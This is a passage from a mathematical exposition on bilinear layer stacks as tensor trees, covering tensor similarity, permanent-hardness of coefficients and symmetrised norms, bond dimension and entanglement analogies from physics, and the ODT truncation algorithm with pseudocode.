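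For the two-layer stack $y=z_1z_2$, the first step gives $G^{(1)}=\begin{pmatrix}10&2\\2&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}$. The second layer has a single product, so the second step gives $\tfrac12(10\cdot\tfrac12+2\cdot2)=4.5$. The tensor has four entries of 1, from the $x_1^2x_2^2$ term, and eight entries of $\tfrac14$, from the other two terms, and their squares also sum to 4.5.

The formula that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues give for the final product omits the $\tfrac12$ that appears in their definition of the symmetrised layer. Each core in the tree then contributes an extra factor of 2, so the inner product is too large by a factor of $2^{2^L-1}$, which is 2 for one layer, 8 for two, 128 for three and 32,768 for four. Cosines are unaffected because this factor cancels, but a norm computed with the recursion is correct only if the $\tfrac12$ is restored.

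### Tensor similarity

The cosine is what Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues wanted the recursion for. Their tensor similarity, the weight comparison behind the backdoor example in the first section, divides the inner product of two stacks by both norms:

$$\mathrm{sim}(A,B)=\frac{\langle A\,|\,B\rangle}{\|A\|\,\|B\|}.$$

The cosine similarity lies between $-1$ and 1, and computing it takes three runs of the recursion. The hidden layers of the two networks may have different widths, in which case $G$ is rectangular. Reordering the neurons doesn't change the similarity, nor does any other change of basis inside a bond, because inserting a matrix and its inverse between two cores leaves the global tensor unchanged.

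Two refinements need almost no extra computation. The diagonal of $G^{(L)}$ already contains the inner product for each output separately, so one can compare, for example, only the parts of two classifiers that compute the output for the digit 9. One can also measure similarity to a change between two checkpoints $B$ and $C$, since $\langle A\,|\,B-C\rangle = \langle A\,|\,B\rangle-\langle A\,|\,C\rangle$.

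The same trick gives the distance between a stack and a smaller one meant to replace it:

$$\|B-C\|^2=\langle B\,|\,B\rangle-2\langle B\,|\,C\rangle+\langle C\,|\,C\rangle .$$

This is exact up to rounding. When the two stacks are nearly equal, though, the subtraction cancels most of the digits, so double precision resolves relative distances only down to about $10^{-8}$.

### Same function, different trees

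Two stacks that compute the same function can have a similarity of 0, the same score as unrelated functions. For example, one stack can compute $x_1^2x_2^2$ by squaring each input and multiplying the squares, $y=(x_1^2)(x_2^2)$, and another by multiplying the inputs and squaring the product, $y=(x_1x_2)^2$. In the recursion, $G^{(1)}$ compares the first stack's first-layer outputs, $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$, with the second's, $x_1x_2$. These have no tensor entries in common, so $G^{(1)}$ is zero, which makes $G^{(2)}$ and the similarity zero too.

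The global tensors show how this happens. The two networks fill the six positions for $x_1^2x_2^2$ differently:

| Position | $(x_1^2)(x_2^2)$ | $(x_1x_2)^2$ | Average over all orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1122, 2211 | 1/2 each | 0 | 1/6 each |
| 1212, 1221, 2112, 2121 | 0 | 1/4 each | 1/6 each |
| Squared norm | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/6 |

The squared norms of 1/2 and 1/4 are squared tree norms. The tree norm is the Frobenius norm of the global tensor produced by the tree, with each core symmetrised. The symmetrised norm is the Frobenius norm after averaging that tensor over all orders of its input indices. It depends only on the function, so it is the same for both networks.

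With the constant input, the same thing happens to much more ordinary functions. One network can multiply $x_1$ by $x_2$ in its first layer and pass the product on. Another can pass $x_1$ and $x_2$ through its first layer and multiply them in its second. Both compute $x_1x_2$, but their tree similarity is 0. The score can therefore depend on which layer does the multiplication, even though this can't be determined from the network's outputs.

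The problem gets worse with depth. The layerwise symmetrisation covers only swaps of the two branches under any core, which give 8 of the 24 orders of the input indices for two layers, 128 of 40,320 for three, and 32,768 of about $2\times10^{13}$ for four. Three layers can multiply eight different inputs together in $40{,}320/128=315$ ways, depending on how the inputs are paired. All 315 networks compute the same product, but the similarity between any two of them is 0.

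Averaging a tensor over all orders of its indices never increases its norm, so the tree norm is an upper bound on the symmetrised norm. The bound can be loose. For example, the stack $y=(x_1^2)(x_2^2)-(x_1x_2)^2$ outputs zero for every input, so its symmetrised norm is zero, but its squared tree norm is $\tfrac12+\tfrac14=\tfrac34$.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues prove that, with symmetrisation over all orders, tensor similarity equals 1 exactly when one network's function is a positive multiple of the other's. They explain in an appendix that symmetrising a deep model this way would require the full global tensor and would destroy the tree, so they symmetrise only layer by layer. They argue that this still permits a principled comparison of models with the same tree decomposition. The two networks for $x_1^2x_2^2$ are a counterexample. They have the same tree and, once the second is padded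 with an unused unit, the same widths.

If the layerwise similarity is 1, the tensors are proportional and so are the functions. A lower score does not rule out proportional functions. For a single bilinear layer, the two kinds of symmetrisation coincide, so the full theorem holds. Most of the paper's experiments fall under this case. The score is probably also fairly reliable for comparing checkpoints from one training run, since their weights change gradually. It is less reliable for two networks trained from different random starts, because they may spread the same products over their layers differently.

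### Averages over Gaussian inputs

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also compare the two networks by their behaviour. They average the inner product of the networks' outputs, $\langle\mathcal A(x),\mathcal B(x)\rangle$, over inputs whose entries are independent standard Gaussians. This average depends only on the functions the networks compute, so the two networks for $x_1^2x_2^2$ would score exactly 1.

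The average has a closed form. By a theorem of Isserlis, the average of a product of standard Gaussian variables equals the number of ways to pair up its factors so that both members of each pair are the same variable. Applied to two polynomials whose terms all have degree $n$, with fully symmetrised tensors $A$ and $B$, this gives

$$\mathbb E\,\langle\mathcal A(x),\mathcal B(x)\rangle=\sum_{m=0}^{\lfloor n/2\rfloor}c_{n,m}\,\langle\tau^mA,\tau^mB\rangle ,$$

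where $\tau$ joins two input legs of the same tensor and $c_{n,m}$ counts the pairings in which $m$ pairs lie inside $A$ and $m$ inside $B$. For one output and one layer the formula is short. With the interaction matrix $Q$, the average of $y^2$ is $2\|Q\|^2+(\operatorname{tr}Q)^2$, where the trace adds up the diagonal. In the running example this is $2\cdot10+2^2=24$.

For two layers, the formula needs the fully symmetrised tensor, which is the tensor averaged over all orderings of its indices. In the example $x_1^2x_2^2$, $n=4$ and the coefficients are $c_{4,0}=24$, $c_{4,1}=72$ and $c_{4,2}=9$. The formula then gives $24\cdot\tfrac16+72\cdot\tfrac1{18}+9\cdot\tfrac19=4+4+1=9$, which matches the known average of $x_1^4x_2^4$, $3\cdot3=9$.

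The Gram recursion cannot compute these sums. It works because each branch of one tree is contracted only with the matching branch of the other, whereas the Gaussian pairings join legs from different branches and legs of the same tree, which creates loops in the diagram. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues require the measure to preserve the tree shape for the recursion to apply. They state the Gaussian formula for the global tensor but give no recursion for it at depth, so at two or more layers their explicit algorithm computes the layerwise similarity. The derivation also assumes every input is Gaussian, so the appended constant needs separate treatment.

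*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) gives approximate methods for a closely related problem, estimating the average output of an arithmetic circuit on independent Gaussian inputs. Its algorithm moves through the circuit and tracks the averages of all polynomials up to a fixed degree in the intermediate values. A version that needs less computation tracks only selected polynomials and treats everything else as independent, but it can return a negative estimate for the average of a square, and the paper does not fix this.

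### One coefficient and the permanent

The coefficient of $x_1x_2\cdots x_n$ in a product of $n=2^L$ linear functions is the permanent of the matrix of their coefficients, which is a determinant without the minus signs. An $L$-layer stack can compute this product. The first layer's matrix $L$ holds half of the functions in its rows, its matrix $R$ holds the other half, and $D$ is the identity. Each later layer multiplies the results in pairs until a single number is left. For $(3x_1+x_2)(2x_1+5x_2)$, the coefficient of $x_1x_2$ is $3\cdot5+1\cdot2=17$, the permanent of $\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\2&5\end{pmatrix}$.

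The permanent of a matrix of zeros and ones counts matchings, such as the ways to give $n$ people one job each when each person can do only some of the jobs. Valiant proved in 1979 that computing it is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. *SUPERMAN* (Elbek, Taşyaran et al., 2025) states that no algorithm computes the permanent in polynomial time unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. A method that could extract any coefficient from any stack in time polynomial in the stack's size and degree would also compute the permanent in polynomial time.

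The best general method goes back to Ryser. For a stack, it runs the network on every combination of zeros and ones for the $n$ inputs, with all other inputs set to zero, and adds the outputs with alternating signs. In the small example this gives $f(1,1)-f(1,0)-f(0,1)+f(0,0)=28-6-5+0=17$. The signs cancel every term in which one of the $n$ inputs is missing. Since the degree is only $n$, the only term left is $x_1x_2\cdots x_n$, so the sum is its coefficient. The argument doesn't require the stack to be a product of linear functions, so the method works for any stack of $L$ layers.

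But there are $2^n$ such inputs. *Computing Permanents on a Trellis* (2021) counts exactly $(n-1)(2^n-1)$ multiplications for Ryser's formula. With five layers, $n$ is 32 and the formula takes $1.3\times10^{11}$ multiplications, or about two minutes at a billion per second. With six layers, $n$ is 64 and it takes $1.2\times10^{21}$, or about 37,000 years at the same speed.

Better hardware raises the limit only slightly. Elbek and colleagues visit the subsets in an order that changes one column at a time, which reduces the additions by a factor of about $n$, and they use a symmetry to halve the number of subsets. Their software computed the permanent of a 56-by-56 matrix, the largest they had found reported, in 99,272 seconds on eight Nvidia A100 GPUs. At the same rate, a 64-by-64 matrix would take roughly eleven months. Seven layers would need a 128-by-128 matrix, which would take more than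 $10^{19}$ years.

These are worst cases, and most coefficients an analyst would ask about are easier to compute. To find the coefficient of $x_1x_2x_3x_4$ in a deep stack with a constant input, one can set the other inputs to zero and keep only the terms that divide $x_1x_2x_3x_4$ at each layer. Each hidden unit has 16 such terms, at any depth. With $k$ different inputs there are $2^k$, and multiplying two tables of these terms takes $3^k$ multiplications. *Approximating Multilinear Monomial Coefficients and Maximum Multilinear Monomials in Multivariate Polynomials* (2010) gives an algorithm with this $3^k$ growth for arithmetic circuits in general and proves that the problem is #P-hard. The exponential growth comes from the number of different inputs in the term, and depth only raises the maximum number of different inputs a term can have.

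According to *Efficient computation of permanents, with applications to boson sampling and random matrices* (2019), repeated columns also make Ryser's formula faster, and the permanent of an $n \times n$ matrix of rank $r$ can be computed in time that grows like $n^{cr}$ for some constant $c$. In a product of linear functions, columns repeat when an input appears more than once in the term, and the rank is low when the functions depend on only a few linear combinations of the inputs.

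### The symmetrised norm

If we had all the coefficients, we could easily compute the squared symmetrised norm by squaring each coefficient, dividing by the number of distinct orderings of its term's factors, and adding the results. For $y=z_1z_2=x_1^3x_2+4x_1^2x_2^2+x_1x_2^3$ this gives $\tfrac14+\tfrac{16}6+\tfrac14\approx3.17$, compared with a squared tree norm of 4.5.

For two layers, the squared symmetrised norm can also be computed from two contractions. Of the 24 orders of the four input legs, 8 preserve the tree's pairing of legs, and each gives the squared tree norm. The other 16 all give the same crossed sum, $X=\sum T_{jkst}T_{jskt}$, in which each branch of one tree shares a leg with both branches of the other. The squared symmetrised norm is therefore one third of the squared tree norm plus two thirds of $X$. In the example $X$ is 2.5, and $1.5+1.67$ gives 3.17 again. The crossed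 sum is practical to compute at two layers. With three layers there are many kinds of crossing, and each needs intermediate tensors far larger than the $h$-by-$h$ matrices of the recursion.

In general no shortcut should be expected, because this norm is also a permanent in disguise. Take a product of $n$ linear functions with weight vectors $v_1,\dots,v_n$, and let $M$ be the matrix of their inner products, $M_{ij}=v_i\cdot v_j$. Averaging over all orders gives

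$$\|\cdot\|_{\text{sym}}^2=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\sigma}\prod_i v_i\cdot v_{\sigma(i)}=\frac{\operatorname{perm}(M)}{n!},$$

where $\sigma$ runs over all permutations. For $(3x_1+x_2)(2x_1+5x_2)$ the matrix is $\begin{pmatrix}10&11\\11&29\end{pmatrix}$, its permanent is 411, and half of that is 205.5. The coefficients 6, 17 and 5 give the same: $36+\tfrac{289}2+25=205.5$.

A matrix of inner products is positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues. *New Hardness Results for the Permanent Using Linear Optics* (2016) proves that computing the permanent of such matrices exactly is still #P-hard, and *Inapproximability of Positive Semidefinite Permanents and Quantum State Tomography* (Meiburg, 2021) shows that even approximating it within a constant factor is NP-hard. The algorithms with a guarantee have an approximation factor that grows exponentially with $n$. The best guarantee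 is a factor of about $e^{0.577n}$, from *Optimal $e^{(\gamma+o(1))n}$-Approximation of the Permanent of Positive Semidefinite Matrices* (2026), which would be about $10^8$ for five layers.

We can still estimate the symmetrised norm by running the network on random complex inputs and averaging the squared magnitude of its output. *Maximizing Products of Linear Forms, and The Permanent of Positive Semidefinite Matrices* (Yuan and Parrilo, 2020) uses the fact that the permanent of $M$ equals the average of $\prod_i|v_i\cdot z|^2$ over vectors $z$ of independent complex Gaussian numbers. Similarly, for any stack $f$ of degree $n$, if we treat the constant input as one more variable, the squared symmetrised norm is the average of $|f(z)|^2$ divided by $n!$. For $x_1^2x_2^2$ the average is 4, which gives $4/24 = \tfrac16$, as before.

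The number of samples needed depends on the function and can be very large. For a stack that only squares one input at each layer, reaching an error of about 10% takes 1.3 million samples with three layers and 60 billion with four, because rare large values of $z$ dominate the average.

The table shows how much computation each kind of question takes at width 256. "Exact" means exact up to rounding error, and "any depth" assumes rescaling between layers to prevent overflow.

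| Question | Work required | Depth with an exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| Output for one input | About $2\times10^5$ multiplications per layer | Any |
| One tree entry | Up to $2^L-1$ core evaluations, or $(k+1)L$ if only $k$ indices are not the constant | About 20 layers for an arbitrary entry, any depth for small $k$ |
| Tree norm, or tree inner product of two stacks | About $1.3\times10^8$ multiplications per layer | Any |
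| One monomial coefficient | Grows like $3^k$ with the number $k$ of different inputs in the term, or $2^n$ network runs for a term with $n=2^L$ different inputs | Any depth up to about 20 different inputs, 5 layers if all $2^L$ factors differ |
| Symmetrised norm | All coefficients, or every crossed contraction | 2 layers by writing out the coefficients, about 5 with only ten inputs |

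## Bond dimension and when a small one is enough

A stack of width 256 passes 256 numbers from each layer to the next, but its global tensor may depend strongly on only a few of these 256 directions. If so, a much narrower stack could compute nearly the same polynomial. Physicists have worked on this problem for decades with tensors of a different origin. They can measure how many directions matter, and they have proved that a few are enough for some tensors.

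### Cutting a bond

Removing one bond splits the tree into the branch below the bond and everything else, including the output. The cut at that bond is the global tensor rearranged as a matrix, with one row for each combination of the input indices in the branch and one column for each combination of the remaining indices. The singular values of the bond are the singular values of this matrix.

For example, take four inputs and a first layer that squares each of them, $z_i=x_i^2$. The second layer has a single output,

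$$y=5z_1^2+3z_2^2+z_3^2+z_4^2=5x_1^4+3x_2^4+x_3^4+x_4^4 .$$

The global tensor has $4^4=256$ entries, of which four are nonzero: $T_{1111}=5$, $T_{2222}=3$, $T_{3333}=1$ and $T_{4444}=1$. Cutting the bond above the left branch gives a 16-by-16 matrix, with the first two indices labeling the rows and the last two labeling the columns. Its only nonzero entries are 5, 3, 1 and 1 on the diagonal, so these are the bond's nonzero singular values.

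The bond dimension is 4 because the index joining the two layers takes four values. The cut matrix is a product of a 16-by-4 matrix for the branch and a 4-by-16 matrix for the rest, so its rank cannot exceed 4. Conversely, the SVD factors any matrix of rank $\rho$ into such a product, with a joining index that takes only $\rho$ values. The rank at the cut is therefore the smallest bond dimension that represents the tensor exactly.

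These singular values depend on the layers on both sides of the bond. The first layer's core has four singular values, all equal to 1, so the first layer alone gives no reason to drop any of its four outputs. Only the second layer makes $z_1$ five times as important as $z_4$. Decomposing each layer separately can therefore miss structure that the global cut reveals, and Dooms and colleagues found that this happens in a trained stack too.

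Like the tree norm, the singular values depend on the tree as well as the function. For the two stacks that compute $x_1^2x_2^2$ in the previous section, the cut above the left branch gives two singular values of $\tfrac12$ for $(x_1^2)(x_2^2)$ and one for $(x_1x_2)^2$. Averaging over all orders of the indices gives the fully symmetric tensor, which has three singular values, $\tfrac13$, $\tfrac16$ and $\tfrac16$. The same polynomial therefore needs a bond dimension of 2, 1 or 3, depending on which of these tensors represents it.

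### Four numbers for one spectrum

The singular values of a bond, sorted by size, form its spectrum. The squares of 5, 3, 1 and 1 add up to 36, the squared tree norm. Dividing each square by this total gives the share of each direction, $p_i=\sigma_i^2/\sum_j\sigma_j^2$, here 0.694, 0.25, 0.028 and 0.028. Several measures turn these shares into one number:

| Measure | Formula | Value for 5, 3, 1, 1 |
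|---|---|---|
| Exact bond dimension | Number of nonzero $\sigma_i$ | 4 |
| Entanglement entropy $S$ | $-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$ | 0.80 |
| Exponential of the entropy | $e^S$ | 2.22 |
| Effective dimension | $1/\sum_i p_i^2$ | 1.83 |

Four equal singular values would give an entropy of $\ln 4\approx1.39$ and a value of 4 in all the other rows. A single nonzero singular value would give an entropy of 0 and a value of 1 in those rows. The entropy of a bond with $\chi$ singular values is at most $\ln\chi$.

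The name "entanglement" comes from quantum mechanics, where this entropy measures how strongly two parts of a system are correlated. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply the same formula to language-model weights in *Artificial Entanglement in the Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*. They stress that it is purely a mathematical tool, since nothing in such a model is quantum.

"Effective dimension" here means $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, but the term has no standard formula. *Entangling power of neural networks* (2026) uses the exponential of the largest entropy that a network can generate between two groups of variables. Dooms and colleagues tabulate an "effective ($L_2$) bond dimension" without giving a formula, so their values are safer to compare with one another than with values from other work.

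These averages can hide a long tail. Suppose one direction holds 90% of the total and 1,000 others share the remaining 10% equally. The effective dimension is 1.23 and $e^S$ is 2.76, but keeping 99% of the total requires 901 directions. Deciding how far to shrink a bond therefore requires the discarded weight, which is the sum of the squared singular values removed. In the small example, keeping the two strongest directions discards a weight of 2 out of 36, for a relative error of $\sqrt{2/36}\approx24\%$.

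### How physics came to rely on small bonds

The state of $n$ quantum spins, each pointing up or down, is a tensor with $n$ two-valued indices and so $2^n$ entries. A matrix product state stores it as a chain of third-order cores. Each core holds one matrix for each value of its index, and an entry of the tensor is the product of the matrices that its indices select. For 100 spins and a bond dimension of 100, the cores hold at most two million numbers, while the full tensor has about $1.3\times10^{30}$ entries.

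Several fields developed this format separately. *Entanglement and tensor network states* (2013) traces it to "finitely correlated states" in mathematical physics, a numerical method that Steven White proposed in the same year as those states, and the "tensor train" in mathematics. Specialists noticed the connection between the first two only much later.

White's method is the density-matrix renormalisation group (DMRG). Sierra and Martín-Delgado date it to 1992 in *The Density Matrix Renormalization Group, Quantum Groups and Conformal Field Theory*. It searches for the ground state, the state of lowest energy. The modern algorithm merges two neighbouring cores of the chain and adjusts the merged core to lower the energy, keeping the other cores fixed. It then splits the merged core with an SVD, keeps the largest singular values up to a chosen bond dimension, and moves on to the next pair.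 The density matrix in the name is the Gram matrix of the bond, and its eigenvalues are the squared singular values at the cut.

Schollwöck, in *The density-matrix renormalization group*, writes that the method has achieved unprecedented precision for one-dimensional quantum systems and calls it the method of choice for them. A later review, *The density-matrix renormalization group in the age of matrix product states* (2010), describes the method in terms of chains of tensors.

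In 2003 and 2004, Guifré Vidal extended the idea to states that change with time. His algorithm divides time into short steps and approximates each step by operations on neighbouring pairs of spins. Each operation merges two cores, and splitting them again can produce $2\chi$ singular values where the bond had $\chi$. The algorithm keeps only the largest $\chi$ after every operation, because the bonds could otherwise keep doubling. This truncation holds the amount of computation per operation fixed, and the result is accurate as long as the discarded singular values stay small.

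Most states need a large bond dimension, and all of this would be useless if the states of interest did too. In a typical state of 100 spins, the cut in the middle has about $2^{50}\approx10^{15}$ singular values of comparable size. In such states, the entropy of a block of spins grows in proportion to the number of spins it contains, which physicists call a volume law.

Ground states, by contrast, commonly obey an area law, under which the entropy of a block grows only with the size of its boundary. In a chain, a block's boundary is one or two points however long the block is, so the entropy stays below a constant. Matthew Hastings proved this in 2007 for ground states of chains with short-range interactions and an energy gap, which is a minimum energy needed to leave the ground state. According to *Bound on entanglement in neural quantum states* (2025), physicists widely believe that gapped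 ground states in higher dimensions also obey an area law, but this has been proved only in one dimension.

A bounded entropy does not quite guarantee a small bond dimension, because of the long tails described above. Frank Verstraete and Ignacio Cirac dealt with this in 2006 by using a Rényi entropy of order below one, which gives small singular values more weight. If this entropy grows at most logarithmically with the length of the chain, a bond dimension that grows polynomially with the length is enough for any fixed accuracy. Under a volume law, the bond dimension needed grows exponentially.

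### Trees of layers and chains of inputs

The physicists' chain has one index per spin. A bilinear stack can be written similarly, with one index per input coordinate, or left as a tree of layers, and these two forms behave very differently.

In the tree, the cut matrix at any bond between layers is a product of two matrices with inner dimension $h$, the layer width. Its rank is therefore at most $h$, however deep the stack is and however many inputs lie under the branch. Rewriting the cores doesn't have to widen the bonds either. Dooms and colleagues use a reduced matrix factorisation that keeps every bond at or below its original size.

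To get the chain, collect the coefficients of the polynomial in a tensor with one index for each input, where the value of the index is the exponent of that input. The term $x_1^3x_2$ sits at position $(3,1,0,\dots,0)$. A cut now separates the first $k$ inputs from the others. Its rank is the smallest number of terms in a sum

$$f=\sum_i u_i(x_1,\dots,x_k)\,v_i(x_{k+1},\dots,x_d).$$

A linear function always has rank 2 if inputs on both sides of the cut contribute to it. It is $a+b$, where $a$ depends on the left inputs and $b$ on the right ones, and this equals $a\cdot1+1\cdot b$. With three inputs the chain is

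$$a_1x_1+a_2x_2+a_3x_3=\begin{pmatrix}1&a_1x_1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&a_2x_2\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}a_3x_3\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Eigel, Miranda and colleagues (2025), in *Approximation and learning with compositional tensor trains*, prove the general statement for any number of inputs.

Multiplying two functions can multiply their ranks. If $f$ is a sum of $r$ terms $u_iv_i$ and $g$ is a sum of $s$ terms $u'_jv'_j$, then $fg$ is a sum of the $rs$ terms $(u_iu'_j)(v_iv'_j)$. This applies to every pair of numbers multiplied by the elementwise product in a bilinear layer. Squaring $f$ gives only $r(r+1)/2$ terms, because swapping $i$ and $j$ gives the same term. A linear function has rank at most 2, so squaring it four times gives successive bounds of 3, 6, 21 and 231.

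These bounds are far too high. By the binomial theorem,

$$(a+b)^n=\sum_{k=0}^n\binom nk a^kb^{n-k},$$

which has only $n+1$ terms, and no shorter sum exists. The true ranks after each squaring are 3, 5, 9 and 17. The extra terms appear because the squaring rule cannot detect that many of its products coincide. For example, the square of $(a+b)^2$ contains both $a^2\cdot b^2$ and $(ab)\cdot(ab)$.

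The remedy, as in Vidal's algorithm, is to compress after every multiplication. An SVD at the cut removes the redundant terms without error.

| Power of the linear function | Bound without compression | Bound when compressing after each squaring | True rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 8 | 21 | 15 | 9 |
| 16 | 231 | 45 | 17 |

Storage grows with the square of the bond dimension, so at the sixteenth power the uncompressed chain is about 185 times as large as necessary. Allowing a small error reduces storage further. For $(x_1+x_2)^{16}$ the singular values are the binomial coefficients $\binom{16}{k}$, from 12,870 in the middle down to 1 at either end. Keeping the largest 11 of the 17 gives a relative error of 0.7%.

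Powers of one linear function are an easy case. In a general polynomial of degree $n=2^L$, each term has degree at most $n/2$ in the inputs left of the cut or less than $n/2$ in those right of it. The rank across the cut is therefore at most the number of possible left factors of degree at most $n/2$ plus the number of possible right factors of degree less than $n/2$. With 256 inputs and a cut in the middle, this bound is 130 for one layer, 8,514 for two and about 12 million for three. The corresponding bonds in a tree of width 256 have dimension at most 256.

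Chain ranks also depend on the order of the inputs. *Composition and tensor train structure in polynomial optimization* (Balada Gaggioli, Henrion and Korda, 2026) gives the example of the product of the factors $1+x_ix_{i+1}$. In the natural order, every bond has dimension 2. If there are six inputs and the odd-numbered ones come first, the bond dimensions are 2, 6, 18, 6 and 2, because the middle cut then separates every input from its neighbours. The 256 outputs of an embedding matrix have no natural order, unlike spins on a physical chain.

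Another example from Balada Gaggioli and colleagues shows that a chain can need a large bond dimension to compute what a bilinear stack computes easily. Define $s_1=x_1$ and $s_i=s_{i-1}^2+x_i$. Each step needs only one number from the previous step, and a bilinear stack can compute the recursion by squaring that number in each layer. They show that a chain linear in its state must pass along more and more powers of $s_i$ as the recursion gets longer. For ten inputs, the result is a polynomial of degree 256 in $x_1^2$, so the first bond needs dimension 257.

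For this reason, Eigel and colleagues compose several low-rank chains instead of using a single one. In experiments they describe, Gaussian functions of 15 variables, whose variables interact only through blocks of rank 4, needed a maximum chain rank close to 100 for a relative accuracy of $10^{-4}$.

Nie proves that polynomial networks of a certain form can be converted into chain-like models with a finite bond dimension, but the bound on that dimension is 12 million for three layers. For a deep stack, it is therefore better to keep the tree and look for weak directions in its bonds.

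### From ground states to trained networks

The hope that trained stacks have weak directions to discard rests partly on an analogy with ground states. Hamreras, Singh and Orus (2025) state the analogy most directly in *Tensorization is a powerful but underexplored tool for compression and interpretability*. They argue that real data are highly structured and correlated, and that the activations of a well-trained network should keep these correlations, so its weights must reflect the structure of the data. Relatively small bonds may then be enough to store the weights, much as they are for ground states. Two of the three work at Multiverse Computing, which sells tensor-network compression.

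The argument correctly starts from the fact that a narrower bond approximates any tensor well if the singular values at that bond fall quickly. In physics, even tensors with astronomically many entries can have singular values that fall quickly without anyone designing them to.

The weak point is the claim that training produces fast-falling spectra. In Hastings's theorem, short-range interactions between spins and the energy gap keep the entropy small. Nobody has proved a comparable theorem for trained weights, and it is unclear what would replace these two conditions. The training loss has no obvious counterpart to short-range interactions.

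The tree always satisfies the usual form of the area law. Each branch connects to the rest through one bond of dimension $h$, so its entropy is at most $\ln h$, about 5.5 at width 256, however many inputs lie below it. This bound holds for both trained and random weights. A theorem that explained compression would have to show that the entropy is well below $\ln h$, which the area law does not show.

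Structure in the data also doesn't have to carry over to all of the weights. If no training input has a component along a certain direction, the gradient for the input weights along that direction is zero, and plain gradient descent leaves them at their random starting values. Weight decay would gradually shrink them to near zero. Whether a trained stack has small bonds can therefore depend on the training method as well as the data.

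Random weights compress poorly. Chen and colleagues reshaped a 2048-by-2048 random Gaussian matrix into a tensor with 22 two-valued indices and measured the entropy at every cut of the chain. The entropy closely followed a known formula for random quantum states, growing in proportion to the number of indices on the smaller side of the cut and leveling off at the middle. At the middle cut, the formula gives an entropy of about 7.1, close to the maximum of $\ln2048\approx7.6$.

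Dropping the weaker half of the singular directions of a large random square matrix leaves a relative error of about 33%. To keep the error to 1%, only about 5% of the directions can be dropped. If a bilinear core has independent Gaussian entries, its singular values are even closer to equal. At width 256, it unfolds into a 256-by-65,536 matrix whose singular values all lie within about 6% of their average.

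Training can change how entanglement entropy scales. *Grokking as an entanglement transition in tensor network machine learning* (2025) studies classifiers that are matrix product states. Their entropy followed a volume law before training and grew more slowly with subsystem size afterward. The fits cover only the eight sites nearest each end of the chain, because the finite bond dimension, 400 in most cases, caps the entropy further in.

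The results for larger networks are less encouraging. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned Meta's one-billion-parameter Llama language model and examined the changes to two weight matrices in each attention layer. The entropy of these changes followed a volume law with a dip in the middle, whether they let all weights change or restricted the changes to low rank. The attention matrices that the model computes from text had much lower entropy, close to an area law. So low-entropy attention matrices can come from high-entropy weight changes. The chains Chen and colleagues use also depend on how they reshape each matrix and order its rows and columns, which makes the result hard to apply to the bonds of a tree.

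Hamreras and colleagues support this with a small experiment. They trained a convolutional classifier of handwritten digits with 63,050 parameters, which reached 98.2% accuracy, and a version with small bonds and 19,002 parameters, which reached 97.8%. Handwritten digits are easy to classify, and the second network had small bonds from the start, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training produces weights with small bonds. The more direct evidence comes from Dooms and colleagues, who found steeply falling bond spectra in their trained three-layer stack.

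Many deep networks have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Nie folds these connections into the core, so the stack is still a tree. This is exact only if the layer has the constant input.

The shortcut also affects the spectrum. If the products in the first layer contain no linear terms, the layer's Gram matrix is $\tfrac12I$ from the shortcut plus the contribution of the products. Every direction of the bond then receives a substantial signal from below, even if the layer computes nothing useful there. A direction is therefore weak at the global cut only if the layers above make little use of it.

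Attention, which lets a language model combine information from different words, is harder to treat in the same way. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use a bilinear version without softmax, the exponential normalisation in ordinary attention. It multiplies two attention patterns elementwise and applies the result to the tokens, the pieces of text the model reads. Each pattern has degree 2 in the input and the tokens have degree 1, so one layer is a polynomial of degree 5 and two stacked layers reach degree 25.

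Both patterns and the vector they act on refer to the same source token, and the layer sums over all source tokens. If we treat the whole text as one long vector, the network is still a tree, but each bond then takes a value for every combination of token and direction, which is 25,600 values for 100 tokens at width 256. If we keep the bonds at 256, the shared token index connects the branches a second time and closes a loop. Removing one bond of a loop doesn't split the diagram in two, so the SVD no longer gives the best way to shrink that bond.

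## Truncating a stack of layers step by step

The layers above and below a bond both affect which of its directions are weak, so a method for narrowing bonds must account for both. Dooms and colleagues designed ODT (Orthogonalisation, Diagonalisation and Truncation) to do this for bilinear stacks. ODT rewrites the stack without changing its function, computes the singular values of every bond, and then removes the weak directions from all the bonds together.

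A stack with two inputs is enough to follow the steps. The first layer computes

$$a=x_1^2,\qquad b=10\,x_2^2,$$

and the second computes $y=a^2+0.001\,b^2$. Substituting gives $y=x_1^4+0.1\,x_2^4$, so the global tensor has two nonzero entries, 1 and 0.1, and its norm is $\sqrt{1.01}\approx1.005$. Suppose we want to pass one number between the layers instead of two.

The first layer's core has singular value 10 for $b$ and 1 for $a$, so truncating based on that layer alone would keep $b$ and drop $a$. Without $a$, the stack computes only $0.1\,x_2^4$, and the global tensor loses its entry 1, a relative error of $1/1.005\approx0.995$. Dropping $b$ instead leaves $x_1^4$, with a relative error of $0.1/1.005\approx0.0995$.

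### The algorithm

Let $A^{(\ell)}$ be the symmetrised core of layer $\ell$. The embedding $E$ is a matrix that maps the input to the first bond, and the unembedding $U$ maps the last bond to the outputs. Bond $\ell$ lies directly above layer $\ell$, and bond 0 lies directly above $E$. In pseudocode, ODT is:

```
input: E, A[1..L], U, and the number of directions r[0..L] to keep

# upward pass: turn every core into an isometry
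C, A[0] = RQ(E)
for l = 1 to L:
    contract C into both input legs of A[l]
    C, A[l] = RQ(A[l] written as a matrix, one row per output)
U = U C

# downward pass: one Gram matrix per bond
Gram = transpose(U) U
for l = L down to 0:
    V[l] = eigenvectors of Gram for its r[l] largest eigenvalues
    if l > 0:
        Gram = A[l] with Gram on its output leg, contracted with
               a second copy of A[l] over the output leg and one input leg

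# projection
for l = 0 to L:
    A[l] = transpose(V[l]) A[l]
    if l < L: contract V[l] into both input legs of A[l+1]
    else:     U = U V[L]
```

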